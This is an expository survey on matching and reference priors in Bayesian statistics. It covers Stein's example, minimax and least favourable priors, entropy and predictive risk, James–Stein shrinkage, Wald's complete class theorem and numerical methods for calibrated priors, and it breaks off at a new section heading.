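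The ratio θ = μ/σ measures the mean in units of the standard deviation. It is orthogonal to φ = √(μ² + 2σ²), though not to σ, and the information about θ is 2/(θ² + 2). The first-order priors for θ and φ are therefore (θ² + 2)^(−1/2) h(φ). Second-order matching requires h to be constant, and changing variables back to μ and σ then gives the prior 1/σ again.

José Bernardo's 1979 reference prior maximises the information that a large sample is expected to add about the parameter of interest. For μ/σ it corresponds to h(φ) = 1/φ. (Ghosh prints this h as the second-order solution, but the prior he then states, 1/σ, is the right one.) The reference prior is thus only first-order matching for μ/σ, while 1/σ does better than second-order. Berger and Sun (2008) report in *Objective priors for the bivariate normal model* that the bounds from 1/σ are exact for this ratio.

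The two criteria also disagree about the mean of a gamma distribution. Let μ be the mean, λ the shape parameter, and d(λ) = (log Γ)″(λ) − 1/λ the information about λ. The parameters are orthogonal, and any prior of the form g(λ)/μ is first-order matching for μ. The reference prior is √d(λ)/μ, but the only second-order matching prior is λd(λ)/μ.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks. The second-order prior is the reference prior multiplied by λ√d(λ), which falls only from 1 to 0.71 as λ goes from zero to infinity. Switching priors therefore changes the posterior odds of any statement about μ by at most a factor of 1.41, and usually by much less because the data narrow down λ.

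### Exact matching by symmetry

The prior 1/σ does well in the normal model because of a symmetry. If we change the origin and unit of measurement, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, each observation x becomes a + bx. The new data are still normal, with mean a + bμ and standard deviation bσ. The same symmetry holds for any location-scale family, in which each observation is μ + σe and the noise e has a fixed distribution.

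Each pair (μ, σ) defines a transformation that turns the noise e into μ + σe. A prior on these transformations can respect the symmetry in two natural ways, and both kinds of prior are called Haar measures. A left-invariant prior gives a set of transformations the same mass when we follow each of them with a fixed change of unit. A right-invariant prior does so when we apply the fixed change to the noise first. In a location-scale family, the left-invariant density is 1/σ², which is also the Jeffreys prior, and the right-invariant density is 1/σ.

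DiCiccio, Kuffner and Young (2016), in *A simple analysis of the exact probability matching prior*, show why the right-invariant prior matches exactly. Let μ̂ and σ̂ be the maximum likelihood estimates, and define

Q₁ = (μ̂ − μ)/σ̂ and Q₂ = σ̂/σ.

They hold fixed the configuration of the sample, meaning the values a_i = (x_i − μ̂)/σ̂, because its distribution does not depend on the parameters. Among samples with this configuration, the joint density of Q₁ and Q₂ at (q₁, q₂) is proportional to

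q₂^(n−1) ∏ f(q₁q₂ + q₂a_i),

where f is the density of the noise. This is a statement about random data with μ and σ fixed. DiCiccio and colleagues then hold the data fixed and compute the posterior density of the same two quantities under the prior 1/σ. It is the same expression. Since μ = μ̂ − σ̂Q₁ and σ = σ̂/Q₂, posterior bounds for μ and for σ are also exact confidence bounds.

The result holds for noise of any known shape, even when the integrals have no closed form. It also holds within each set of samples that share a configuration, which is stronger than coverage over all samples. Replacing 1/σ with 1/σ² multiplies the posterior density by an extra q₂, which for normal data gives the Jeffreys posterior its surplus degree of freedom. Jeffreys recommended 1/σ over his own general rule for these models. Statisticians had asserted exact matching since Peers in 1965, but DiCiccio and colleagues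 could find no direct proof of the general case.

Symmetry can even make a problem easier when there are more unknowns. For the correlation ρ of two normal variables with known means and variances, no prior gives second-order matching. When the means and variances are unknown as well, there is a prior that matches exactly. Berger and Sun prove this for the right-invariant prior

1/[σ₁²(1 − ρ²)],

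which gives exact bounds for ρ with as few as three pairs of observations. Standard software had been using approximations. With the extra parameters free, we can rescale each variable and add a multiple of the first to the second without leaving the model, so the symmetry argument applies. The exactness has a price, because the prior leads to a marginalisation paradox, an inconsistency that can arise with improper priors. Berger and Sun know of no way to decide which of the two goals should win.

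They also warn that exact matching priors are rare. A model may have several right-invariant priors. Exchanging the roles of the two variables gives 1/[σ₂²(1 − ρ²)], which is as good for ρ but suits the mean and standard deviation of the second variable instead of those of the first. Berger and colleagues report that averaging the two densities gives a prior worse than either, and they prefer the geometric mean, 1/[σ₁σ₂(1 − ρ²)], for general use.

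### Why no single prior serves every question

In 1959 Charles Stein published an example in which a prior gives accurate coverage for each parameter separately but fails for a function of all of them. There are 100 independent observations x_i, each from a normal distribution with its own mean μ_i and variance 1, and every mean has a flat prior. The posterior for each μ_i is N(x_i, 1), and its credible intervals have exact coverage. The function is the sum of squares ψ = Σμ_i², whose true value we assume is 100.

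The observed sum T = Σx_i² is too large on average, because the noise in each observation adds 1 to the expected square. Its expected value is 200. Under the posterior, each μ_i is x_i plus fresh noise of variance 1, which adds another 100. The posterior mean of ψ is T + 100, or about 300, and the posterior variance is 2(100 + 2T), or about 1,000. This gives a standard deviation of about 32 and a typical 95% interval from roughly 240 to 365. The interval would reach down to the true value only if T fell to about 36, more than six standard deviations below its mean, which never happens in practice.

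Berger and colleagues show that as the number of means grows, the posterior for the average of the μ_i² concentrates sharply around a value that is too large by 2, so more data of the same kind do not help. They also find that replacing the flat priors with vague proper ones, such as a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1,000, makes virtually no difference. This matters because many analysts believe vague proper priors are safe and use them for that reason.

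The problem comes from the joint effect of the 100 flat priors. In 100 dimensions, the volume of a thin shell of radius r is proportional to r^99, so the joint prior puts far more weight on large sums of squares than on small ones. The implied prior density of ψ is proportional to ψ^49. This weighting has little effect on any single mean, but it outweighs the data about ψ.

Tibshirani's solution gives a better prior for this question. The distance r = √ψ of the vector of means from zero is orthogonal to its direction, and the information about r is 1. A matching prior is therefore flat in r and can have any distribution over directions, though a uniform one is the natural choice. The prior density for the means is then proportional to 1/r^99, which cancels the growth in volume. When T = 200, the posterior for ψ is centred a little below 100 with a standard deviation of about 25.

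But the prior that is flat in r can be badly wrong about individual means. Suppose one of the means is 10 and the other 99 are zero, which again makes ψ equal to 100. The observation on the large mean will be close to 10. This prior pulls all the estimates about halfway to zero, so the posterior for the large mean is centred near 5 with a standard deviation of about 1, and its 95% interval misses the true value. The flat prior gives a good interval for this mean but a very poor one for the sum of squares, for which the prior flat in r works well.

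Cox included the sum of squares among eight challenges for theories of inference at a 2017 workshop. Fraser, Reid and Lin (2018), in *When Should Modes of Inference Disagree?*, conclude that calibration has to be specific to the parameter of interest. Statisticians usually compute one joint posterior and derive a distribution for each quantity from it, which will typically not give calibrated answers.

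A large table of counts leads to the opposite error. Berger and colleagues imagine 1,000 categories and three observations, two in one category and one in another. The Jeffreys prior in effect adds half an observation to every category, so the two categories that contain all the data together receive a posterior probability of 0.8%. If only the probability of the category with two observations is of interest, the reference prior for it gives a posterior mean of 0.625. Berger and colleagues know of no model with several parameters for which they would recommend the Jeffreys prior.

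Berger, Bernardo and Sun looked for compromise priors that would do reasonably well on all the main questions. In the table of counts, adding 1/1,000 of an observation to each category gives sensible posterior means of about 0.5 and 0.25 for the two occupied ones. But in their *Rejoinder to Article by Berger, Bernardo, and Sun* (2015), they write that after years of work they "finally admitted" they would not find a general method. They suggest using the reference prior if it is the same for all the natural parameters. If it is not, they suggest building a hierarchical model, in which the parameters share a distribution whose own parameters get a reference prior, or trying the geometric mean of the separate reference priors.

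Sweeting (2011), in *Discussion of “Objective Priors”*, finds it "disturbing" that an analysis should change when the parameter of interest changes. A complex application may involve dozens of quantities of interest, and if each had its own prior, the reported probabilities would not come from a single joint distribution. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to combine the answers, but it matters much less to someone who uses the prior only to construct a confidence interval for one quantity.

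### Highest-density regions and predictions

Quantiles are not the only possible target. A highest-density region contains the parameter values whose posterior density exceeds some threshold, and for a posterior with a single peak it is the shortest credible interval. Ghosh, Santra and Kim (2008), in *Probability matching priors for some parameters of the bivariate normal distribution*, give the equation that a prior must solve if such regions are to have the right coverage up to an error smaller than 1/n. With one parameter it is

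d/dθ [π(θ) I(θ)^(−2) g₃(θ)] + d²/dθ² [π(θ) I(θ)^(−1)] = 0,

which is the second-order quantile equation without its factor of 1/3. The solution no longer has to be the Jeffreys prior, because errors in opposite directions at the two ends of a region can cancel.

For exponential waiting times with rate λ, both the matching prior 1/λ and the flat prior solve this equation. Although the flat prior matched quantiles poorly, its 90% highest-density interval has exactly 90% coverage at any sample size. The posterior distribution of λS is gamma with shape n + 1, while its sampling distribution is gamma with shape n. Their distribution functions differ at x by x^n e^(−x)/n!, which is also the posterior density at x. A highest-density interval has equal density at its two ends, so the differences there cancel and the interval's coverage equals its posterior probability.

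The coverage is exact, but the interval misses much more often on one side than on the other, so it doesn't help an engineer who needs an upper limit on the failure rate. The interval also depends on the scale, so someone who works with the mean waiting time 1/λ would get a different one from the same posterior. Sweeting notes that, with one parameter, any prior gives higher-order matching for some choice of region. Matching for a region is therefore weak support for a prior unless there is an independent reason to want that kind of region.

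A prior is more reassuring when it satisfies several criteria. Ghosh and colleagues consider four: quantiles, highest-density regions, the distribution function of the standardised parameter, and intervals obtained by inverting a likelihood ratio test. In the bivariate normal model, the right-invariant prior 1/[σ₁²(1 − ρ²)] satisfies all four for each of three parameters, including the slope of the regression of the second variable on the first. They caution that other models may have no prior that satisfies all four.

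Sweeting would prefer to judge a prior by its predictions, which do not depend on how the model is parameterised. Let y_γ be the γ-quantile of the posterior predictive distribution for a new observation Y, which averages the model over the posterior. A prior is predictive matching if, with the parameters fixed and both the data and Y random, Y falls below y_γ with probability γ, up to an error that is typically of order 1/n². In location-scale models the prior 1/σ achieves this exactly. With five normal observations, for example, the next observation falls within 3.04 sample standard deviations of the sample mean 95% of the time. DiCiccio and colleagues credit Severini, Mukerjee and Ghosh (2002) with showing more generally that, in models with a suitable group of symmetries, the right-invariant prior gives highest-density prediction regions with exact coverage.

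Predictive matching does not protect against Stein's problem, though. Under the flat priors, the predictive distribution for a new measurement of μ_i is N(x_i, 2), and its intervals have exactly the right coverage for every i. But the same priors give posterior intervals for the sum of the μ_i² that have very poor coverage. A prior that predicts each new observation well may still be wrong about a quantity that combines many parameters, so a statistician who targets predictions still has to specify which predictions matter.

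### A matching prior for small-area estimates

Statistical agencies estimate quantities such as poverty rates for many small areas, each with few survey responses. The usual two-level model treats the survey estimate y_i for area i as normal with mean θ_i, the true value, and known variance D_i. It treats the true values as normal around a regression line, with unknown variance A. The best estimate of θ_i moves y_i a fraction D_i/(A + D_i) of the way to the line, so estimates from noisier surveys move a larger fraction of the way.

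An empirical Bayes analysis estimates A and the regression coefficients from all m areas, then treats the estimates as the true values. The simplest such interval has a coverage error of order 1/m. More recent versions adjust the estimate of A, which reduces the error to order m^(−3/2). This coverage is an average over both the data and the true values θ_i, with A and the regression line fixed, so it is a weaker guarantee than coverage at each fixed θ_i. A fully Bayesian analysis instead puts a prior on A and the coefficients.

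Sen, Hirose and Lahiri (2025), in *Reconciliation of Bayes and empirical Bayes interval estimation*, start from two of the improved empirical Bayes intervals and look for a prior under which they are also credible intervals. With a flat prior on the coefficients, they require the posterior probability of the interval, averaged over data sets, to equal the stated level up to an error smaller than 1/m. The same prior on A works for both intervals:

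π_i(A) ∝ A(A + D_i) Σ_u (A + D_u)^(−2),

where u runs over all the areas. The prior is improper, but its posterior is proper when m exceeds the number of regression coefficients by more than two. If all the surveys have the same variance D, it simplifies to A/(A + D), which Datta, Ghosh and Mukerjee had derived in 2000 by matching quantiles.

A flat prior on A would not reconcile the two analyses. Sen and colleagues' formula for equal variances implies that, with 15 areas and A equal to D, the nominal 95% interval would have an average posterior probability of about 96.5% under this prior.

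One weakness of the reconciliation, from a Bayesian point of view, is that areas with different survey variances get different priors for A, even though A is a single quantity common to all areas. For example, the ratio of the prior density at A = 4 to that at A = 1 is 1.56 times as large for an area with D_i = 1 as for an area with D_i = 4. Sen and colleagues acknowledge that this is unlike ordinary Bayesian inference, which uses one prior for the whole problem.

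The posterior probability is also right only on average over data sets. The expansion includes a term that lowers this probability for areas whose survey estimate is far from the regression line. With 15 areas of equal variance and A = D, an area two standard deviations from the line would have a posterior probability of about 90% for its nominal 95% interval. An agency publishing hundreds of intervals may be content with the average, but a local official who can see that their area is unusual has reason to want the posterior probability for the observed data.

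## Choosing a prior by its risk

A statistician who has to report a single number, such as an estimated defect rate, may care more about the size of the error than about the coverage of an interval. An estimator δ gives the estimate δ(x) from data x, and its risk R(θ, δ) is its expected loss at θ. The risk functions of two estimators often cross, as those of x and x/2 did for the normal mean, so we can seldom tell which estimator is better from their risk functions alone.

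An estimator is inadmissible if some other estimator has risk at least as low at every θ and strictly lower at some θ. Otherwise it is admissible. To choose among admissible estimators, a frequentist can compare their highest risks over all θ. An estimator whose highest risk is as small as possible is minimax. A Bayesian averages the risk over a prior π instead:

r(π, δ) = ∫ R(θ, δ) π(θ) dθ.

The estimator that minimises this average is the Bayes estimator for π, and the minimum is the Bayes risk of π. Under squared error, the Bayes estimator is the posterior mean.

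Although the minimax criterion does not involve a prior, Bayarri and Berger describe Bayesian analysis as the most useful tool for deriving minimax procedures. One looks for the least favourable prior, the one with the highest Bayes risk, and uses its Bayes estimator.

### Constant risk

If the Bayes estimator δ_π for a proper prior π has the same risk at every θ, then δ_π is minimax and π is least favourable.

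For the first claim, take any other estimator δ. Its highest risk is at least its average risk over π, which is at least c because δ_π has the lowest average. For the second, take any other prior τ. Its Bayes risk is the lowest average risk that any estimator achieves over τ, so it cannot exceed the average risk of δ_π over τ, which is c. The same argument works if the risk of δ_π equals c wherever π has mass and is no higher elsewhere.

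An estimator with constant risk need not be minimax if it comes from an improper prior. For one observation x from N(θ, 1), the prior e^(bθ) gives the posterior N(x + b, 1). The estimate x + b has risk 1 + b² at every θ, while x has risk 1. To prove that an estimator from an improper prior is minimax, one also needs proper priors whose Bayes risks approach its constant risk. The flat prior gives the estimate x, and the proper priors N(0, k²) have Bayes risk k²/(1 + k²), which tends to 1 as k grows, so x is minimax.

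### A proportion under squared error

Let X be the number of successes in n trials with success probability p. Under a Beta(a, a) prior, the posterior mean is (X + a)/(n + 2a). Adding its variance to its squared bias gives the risk

[np(1 − p) + a²(1 − 2p)²] / (n + 2a)².

Since (1 − 2p)² = 1 − 4p(1 − p), the terms in p cancel when 4a² = n. The Beta(√n/2, √n/2) prior therefore gives a constant risk of 1/(4(√n + 1)²), which makes it least favourable. With 100 trials, the prior is Beta(5, 5) and the minimax estimate is (X + 5)/110. The table compares the risk of this estimate with that of the raw proportion X/n, and also gives the coverage of the equal-tailed 95% credible interval from the Beta(5, 5) prior.

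| True p | Risk of X/n | Risk of minimax estimate | Coverage of 95% interval, Beta(5, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.00250 | 0.00207 | 96.5% |
| 0.2 | 0.00160 | 0.00207 | 91.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.00090 | 0.00207 | 80.2% |
| 0.01 | 0.00010 | 0.00207 | 0% |

The minimax estimate has the lower risk only when p is between about 0.29 and 0.71. It reduces the risk by 17% at p = 0.5 but more than doubles it at p = 0.1. Few people estimating a defect rate would accept that trade-off. The intervals are worse still. Even with no successes in 100 trials, the interval starts at about 0.015, so no interval from 100 trials can contain 0.01.

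This prior is hard to read as anybody's belief about p, because it narrows around one half as the planned number of trials grows, and planning a larger study is not evidence that p is close to one half. The prior's standard deviation is 0.15 with 100 trials and 0.05 with 10,000 trials, when the prior is Beta(50, 50).

The least favourable prior also changes with the loss, because it is the distribution an opponent would choose for p to make estimation hard, and the loss determines how errors are scored. Suppose the loss is the squared error divided by p(1 − p), which penalises errors more heavily when p is near 0 or 1. The raw proportion then has constant risk 1/n and is the Bayes estimator for the uniform prior, so the uniform prior is least favourable for every n.

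### A mean known to lie in an interval

Suppose an investigator knows that θ lies between −m and m and has one observation x from N(θ, 1). Casella and Strawderman (1981) showed in *Estimating a Bounded Normal Mean* that, when the interval is short, the least favourable prior puts probability 1/2 on each endpoint. The posterior mean under this prior is m·tanh(mx), which moves smoothly from −m to m as x increases.

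Dou and van Eeden (2009), in *Comparisons of the Performances of Estimators of a Bounded Normal Mean*, state that this result holds up to m ≈ 1.0567. In that range the risk is highest at the endpoints, where the prior has all its mass, so the argument for constant risk applies. For larger m, the risk at θ = 0 exceeds the risk at the endpoints, and the two-point prior is no longer least favourable. For m between 1.4 and 1.6, Casella and Strawderman found minimax estimators from a prior on three points, −m, 0 and m. At m = 1.5 the middle point has about a third of the mass.

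Without bounds, the best constant risk is 1. Dou and van Eeden report that using the bounds lowers the worst-case risk by about 80% when m = 0.5, 55% when m = 1 and only 4% when m = 3.

Someone who knew only that a temperature was between −1 and 1 would not be certain that it was exactly −1 or 1. The posterior from the two-point prior also gives probability zero to every value strictly between −1 and 1, whatever the data, so it is useless for saying where θ lies. Because m is measured in standard errors, the prior again depends on the sample size. With nine such observations instead of one, the same bounds correspond to m = 3, and the prior needs more than two points.

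A uniform prior on the interval avoids these oddities, though the maximum risk of its posterior mean is modestly higher than that of the minimax estimator. In *On the estimation of a restricted normal mean*, Gatsonis, MacGibbon and Strawderman show that this posterior mean has lower risk than x throughout the interval, and their numerical results suggest that it performs well compared with the minimax estimators. For most purposes the uniform prior seems the more sensible choice.

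### Entropy risk and reference priors

Under a different loss, the least favourable prior in large samples is the Jeffreys prior. Suppose a statistician must announce a probability density q for the whole data set x before seeing it. The loss is log[f(x | θ)/q(x)], and the expected loss at θ is the entropy risk. In data compression, log(1/q(x)) is the length of the code for x, so this loss is the extra code length that results from not knowing θ.

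Write w for the prior, since π will be needed for the number 3.14. The Bayes choice of q is the average of the model over the prior, m(x) = ∫ f(x | θ) w(θ) dθ. By Bayes' theorem, f(x | θ)/m(x) equals the posterior density of θ divided by its prior density. The Bayes risk is therefore the expected value of

log[w(θ | x)/w(θ)],

which is the expected information that the data add about θ. *Mutual Information, Metric Entropy, and Risk in Estimation of Probability Distributions* states the same identity for the loss accumulated over a sequence of predictions. A reference prior for the whole parameter maximises this quantity in the large-sample limit, so finding it and finding the least favourable prior are the same problem.

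Bertrand Clarke and Andrew Barron solved the problem rigorously in 1994. For a model with d parameters and n observations, the entropy risk at θ is approximately

(d/2) log(n/(2πe)) + log[√det I(θ) / w(θ)].

Only the second term can vary with θ. When w is the Jeffreys prior, that term equals log C for every θ, where C is the integral of √det I(θ) over the allowed region. For any other prior, its average is log C minus the relative entropy of w from the Jeffreys prior. Relative entropy is never negative, so no prior has a higher Bayes risk than the Jeffreys prior in the limit. Clarke and Ghosal trace the result to Ibragimov and Hasminskii in 1973, six years before Bernardo introduced the term "reference prior".

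Takeuchi and Barron (2024), in *Asymptotically Minimax Regret by Bayes Mixtures*, require the parameter to stay in a closed, bounded region away from the edges of the parameter space. The condition matters for a success probability p, where C = π. With 100 trials, the approximate entropy risk under the Jeffreys prior is 2.03 for values of p well inside the range. At p = 0 the risk is 2.88, and the gap of about 0.85 does not shrink as n grows. The Jeffreys prior is still least favourable in the limit, but its risk near the edges is too high for it to be minimax. Priors that put slightly more weight near 0 and 1 correct this.

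Takeuchi and Barron also consider a stricter standard, which requires the loss to be small for every data sequence, not just on average. They find that, outside the exponential families, no prior confined to the model is asymptotically minimax. They get round this by giving a little prior weight to distributions that the model excludes. This is a reasonable way to compress data, but it would be an odd belief for someone who accepted the model.

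When only some parameters are of interest, Ghosh derives the reference prior in two steps. The nuisance parameters first receive the Jeffreys prior that they would have if the parameter of interest were known. The prior for the parameter of interest is then proportional to

exp{average of log √(1/I^(11))},

where the average is over the nuisance parameters and 1/I^(11) is the information about the parameter of interest that remains when the others are unknown. For a normal standard deviation σ, the mean gets a flat prior, the remaining information is 2/σ², and the result is 1/σ, the prior that gave exact coverage.

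These priors are smooth because they are derived in the large-sample limit. Ghosh notes that at a fixed sample size, the prior that maximises expected information may put all its probability on a few separate points, much like the least favourable prior for a bounded mean. A statistician who applied the criterion literally to a sample of five might well have to use such a prior.

### Predicting new observations

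Sweeting objects that entropy risk evaluates predictions of data the statistician already has. Predictions of future observations seem more relevant. Let Y be a new observation and m(y | x) its posterior predictive density. The predictive risk at θ is the expected value of log[f(Y | θ)/m(Y | x)] over both the data and Y.

All smooth priors have the same predictive risk to a first approximation, d/(2n) for a single new observation. They differ in a term of order 1/n². Sweeting, Datta and Ghosh (2006), in *Nonsubjective priors via predictive relative entropy regret*, isolate this term by subtracting the risk of the Jeffreys prior and rescaling. For one parameter, on the scale ψ where the information is 1, their loss can be written as

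L(ψ) = 4u″(ψ)/u(ψ), where u = √w.

For the Jeffreys prior, u is constant and L = 0. A prior that did better everywhere would need a positive function u that curves downwards at every ψ. No such function exists if ψ ranges over the whole real line, because a curve that curves downwards everywhere must eventually cross zero.

For a success probability p, ψ is bounded, and the Beta(3/2, 3/2) prior has slightly lower predictive risk than the Jeffreys prior at moderate p but much higher risk when p is at or near 0 or 1. It appears better for every p strictly between 0 and 1 because L = −4 there. With 100 observations, however, its risk at p = 0 is 0.0147, compared with 0.0050 under the Jeffreys prior, while its gain at moderate p is only about 0.0002. Sweeting and colleagues exclude priors that behave this way and show that the Jeffreys prior is then minimax for any regular one-parameter model.

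With more than one parameter, the Jeffreys prior may not be minimax. For a normal mean and standard deviation, the prior σ^(−a) gives the constant loss ((a − 1)² − 1)/2. The Jeffreys prior has a = 2 and loss 0, while 1/σ has loss −1/2 and is minimax. In a regression with q coefficients, the advantage of 1/σ over the Jeffreys prior grows to q²/2. With ten coefficients and 50 observations, the large-sample formula implies that using 1/σ reduces the predictive risk for one new observation by about 0.01, from roughly 0.11. Here 1/σ is the better prior by both predictive risk and exact coverage.

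Fumiyasu Komaki's *Asymptotically minimax Bayesian predictive densities for multinomial models* (2011) reaches a different verdict on the Jeffreys prior for counts in k categories. After N observations, its predictive risk is approximately

(k − 1)/(2N) + (1/N²) [Σ 1/(24θ_i) − (3k² − 2)/24],

where θ_i is the probability of category i. The terms in 1/θ_i become large for rare categories, and so the Jeffreys prior is not asymptotically minimax. Adding 1 − 1/√6 of an observation to each category, or about 0.59, instead of the Jeffreys prior's half would remove these terms.

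The two results are compatible. With two categories, the terms in 1/θ_i come from the skewness of the score and are the same for every smooth prior. Sweeting and colleagues subtract them along with the risk of the Jeffreys prior, since no choice of prior can remove their source. Komaki keeps them, so a minimax prior has to do better where the problem is hardest. A forecaster who will incur the full loss has reason to prefer Komaki's version, while someone comparing priors can reasonably ignore terms that are the same for all of them.

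### Exact coverage and inadmissible estimates

Coverage and risk conflict most sharply when there are several means. Stein's model has p separate normal means, with one observation of variance 1 on each. The flat prior gives exact coverage for every mean. Its posterior mean is the vector x of observations, whose risk, the expected total squared error, is p. Charles Stein proved in 1956 that x is inadmissible when p is at least three.

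Willard James and Stein gave an explicit improvement in 1961. Their estimator multiplies x by 1 − (p − 2)/|x|², where |x|² is the sum of squared observations, and its risk is

p − (p − 2)² E[1/|X|²].

This is below p whatever the means are. If they are all zero the risk is exactly 2, even with a hundred means.

The same calculation shows why three is the critical number of dimensions. Let m(x) be the average of the model over a prior. The total risk of the posterior mean is p plus the expected value of 4∇²√m/√m, where ∇² is the sum of the second derivatives in each coordinate. This has the same form as the predictive loss L. A prior beats the flat one if √m curves downwards on balance at every point. On a line or in a plane, a positive function with this property must be constant. In three or more dimensions it can vary, as 1/r does in three dimensions, where r is the distance from the origin.

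Stein's shrinkage prior has density r^(2−p), and its posterior mean is minimax and admissible. The prior arises if the means come from a normal distribution with mean zero and an unknown variance, and that variance has a flat prior. Bayarri and Berger describe how Stein's result led statisticians to judge priors for such hierarchical models by admissibility. James Berger and William Strawderman did so in 1996 and found that the common practice of putting flat priors on every top-level parameter can produce inadmissible estimates.

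For a hundred means, the flat prior implies a density for r proportional to r^99, which caused the trouble in Stein's sum-of-squares example. The shrinkage prior implies a density proportional to r, and the prior that matches coverage for the sum of squares implies a constant density. The prior chosen for low total risk is thus much closer to the prior that suits the sum of squares than to the flat prior, which suits individual means.

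Shrinkage again does badly on unusual means. In the earlier example, with one mean at 10 and ninety-nine at zero, the total risk of the James–Stein estimator is about 51, roughly half that of x. But about 25 of this comes from the single large mean, for which x has a risk of only 1. The shrinkage prior's 95% interval for that mean will usually miss, just as the interval from the prior flat in r did. An insurer whose losses depend on the total error across a hundred districts does better with shrinkage, but the unusual district gets a bad estimate and a misleading interval. The dispute over long-run success is partly about whether total error or performance on each mean should take priority.

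Risk can also reveal a fault that is hard to see in a prior's formula. Bayarri and Berger discuss priors for the covariance matrix of several normal variables. The usual choice is the inverse Wishart family, which includes the Jeffreys prior for this problem. The matrix's eigenvalues measure the spread of the data along its principal directions, and the density of these priors, written in terms of the eigenvalues, contains a factor that vanishes when any two are equal. The priors therefore push the estimated eigenvalues apart, although investigators often suspect that the true ones are close. Frequentist work on inadmissible estimates first revealed the problem. A reference prior without this factor often improves estimation of the matrix by around 50%. Subjective Bayesians use inverse Wishart priors too, and few of them would endorse that factor if they noticed it.

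### Wald's complete class theorem

Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, published in its developed form in 1950, gives a general reason why low risk and priors are closely connected. Under certain conditions, every admissible procedure is a Bayes procedure or a limit of Bayes procedures.

In the simplest case, θ can take only k values, so each procedure has k risks, which are the coordinates of a point. Choosing between two procedures at random gives a point on the line segment between theirs, so the set of achievable points is convex. If a procedure is admissible, no achievable point improves on its point, and a flat surface passes through that point with the whole set on one side. The coefficients of the surface cannot be negative. Scaled to add up to 1, they form a prior under which no procedure has a lower average risk than the admissible one.

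*The objective bayesian programme*, a post on the online forum *LessWrong*, suggests that this theorem, read loosely, "compresses the whole philosophical justification of Bayesianism". The post equates the undominated strategies with those that come from well-defined priors. This holds for simple finite problems with a prior that gives every value some probability, but it fails for a normal mean. The estimate x of a single mean is admissible, yet no proper prior has it as its posterior mean. With three means, x is a limit of Bayes estimates but is inadmissible.

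Being a Bayes procedure is also a weak recommendation. An estimator that always gives 0.3 for a proportion, whatever the data, is the Bayes estimator for a prior with all its mass at 0.3. It is admissible because no other estimator has zero risk at p = 0.3. Bayarri and Berger report that even frequentists who care about optimality usually treat the theorem as a mathematical coincidence, useful for eliminating inferior procedures but not for choosing among acceptable ones.

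The theorem implies that someone who judges procedures by risk and wants an admissible one can search only among Bayes procedures and their limits without excluding any admissible procedure. This gives a frequentist good reason to calculate with priors but much weaker reason to believe them, since the theorem supplies a prior for each problem separately and does not require the priors to agree. A statistician who uses the minimax estimate of a proportion for both 100 and 10,000 trials acts as if her prior were Beta(5, 5) in the first study and Beta(50, 50) in the second, even if both studies concern the same p.

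Different priors can also lead to the same procedure. With a single trial, the minimax estimate of p is 1/4 after a failure and 3/4 after a success. These are the posterior means under the Jeffreys prior, Beta(1/2, 1/2), and also under a prior that puts probability 1/2 on each of the values 0.146 and 0.854. The two priors give the same estimates because they have the same mean and variance, and with one trial the estimates depend on nothing else about the prior. Yet the Jeffreys prior puts a probability of about 20% on p being below 0.1, which the two-point prior rules out.

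## Finding calibrated priors by computation

Most of the priors so far have simple formulas because their models have few parameters or a helpful symmetry, but many scientific models have neither. *Probability Matching Priors in LHC Physics* (Baines and Meng, 2007) describes a search for one signal in ten decay channels at once. Each channel is a counting problem like the one in Heinrich and colleagues, with its own ε_i and background b_i, but all ten share the signal rate s. The matching equation for s is therefore a partial differential equation in 21 unknowns. Baines and Meng report that standard software such as Mathematica and Maple can rarely solve such equations, and in many cases cannot solve them even numerically.

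### Approximating a matching prior

With a single nuisance parameter, a numerical solution is feasible. Peers's equation describes a flow through the parameter space, and along each line of flow it reduces to an ordinary differential equation. If each θ_j changes at the rate v_j = I^(j1)/√I^(11), then

d log π/dt = −Σ_j ∂v_j/∂θ_j.

Richard Levine and George Casella solved this numerically in 2003, inside a Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. Such an algorithm samples from the posterior by proposing random moves through the parameter space and accepting or rejecting each one according to the ratio of the posterior densities at the proposed and current points. The algorithm therefore has to compute the prior at every proposed point, tracing a line of flow each time.

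The orthogonal nuisance parameters stay constant along each of these lines. For the ratio μ/σ in the normal model, the nuisance parameter orthogonal to the ratio is √(μ² + 2σ²), so the lines are the curves on which μ² + 2σ² is constant. The numerical method thus does one line at a time what a formula for the orthogonal parameters would do for all the lines at once.

Trevor Sweeting's 2005 method allows several nuisance parameters. It replaces the hardest factor in the matching prior, which comes from the change to orthogonal parameters, with an approximation based on the maximum likelihood estimate. According to Baines and Meng, this requires a non-trivial condition on how the model is parameterised. Sweeting also proposed a Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, so the computation remains heavy. The resulting "prior" depends on the data, so nobody could have written it down before the experiment.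 It therefore can't describe anyone's prior beliefs, but it can still be used to construct confidence intervals.

In 2007 Baines and Meng knew of no published application of either method. As a fallback, they proposed looking for a parameterisation that is nearly orthogonal. They measure how close it is to orthogonal by the share of the information about the parameter of interest that remains when the nuisance parameters are unknown, averaged over a proper distribution for the parameters. If the share is close to 1, they suggest using Tibshirani's formula as though the parameters were orthogonal, then checking the coverage.

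Staicu and Reid avoid sampling altogether, using an approximation to the posterior probability itself. With one parameter ψ, let ℓ be the log-likelihood, ψ̂ its peak, and J its curvature there. Define

r = ±√(2[ℓ(ψ̂) − ℓ(ψ)]) and q = ℓ′(ψ) J^(−1/2) π(ψ̂)/π(ψ),

where r has the sign of ψ̂ − ψ. The posterior probability that the parameter exceeds ψ is then approximately Φ(r + log(q/r)/r). With nuisance parameters, one refits them at each ψ and multiplies q by a ratio of determinants. The prior enters only through its ratio at two points, so there is no need to know it anywhere else.

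The formula is very accurate. For the engineer's five waiting times and the prior 1/λ, the exact posterior probability above the 95% bound is 5%. The formula gives 5.0%, while Φ(r) alone gives 6.6%.

The main computational work is refitting the nuisance parameters at each value of ψ on a grid, which had 200 values in one of Staicu and Reid's examples. The method needs a smooth likelihood, and it gives a distribution for one parameter at a time, without a joint posterior. It can also return an answer when the exact posterior is improper, so the analyst has to check separately that the posterior is proper.

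Staicu and Reid tested their method on 100,000 simulated data sets, each with three groups of ten measurements. Their 95% intervals for the variance within groups covered the true value 94.991% of the time, compared with the 92.3% that Levine and Casella had reported for the same problem. Levine and Casella's prior also solves the matching equation, and intervals from its exact posterior should cover the true value very nearly 95% of the time, because the posterior for this variance depends almost entirely on the variation within groups. The shortfall therefore seems to come from the computation, not the prior.

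### Exact matching priors on compact spaces

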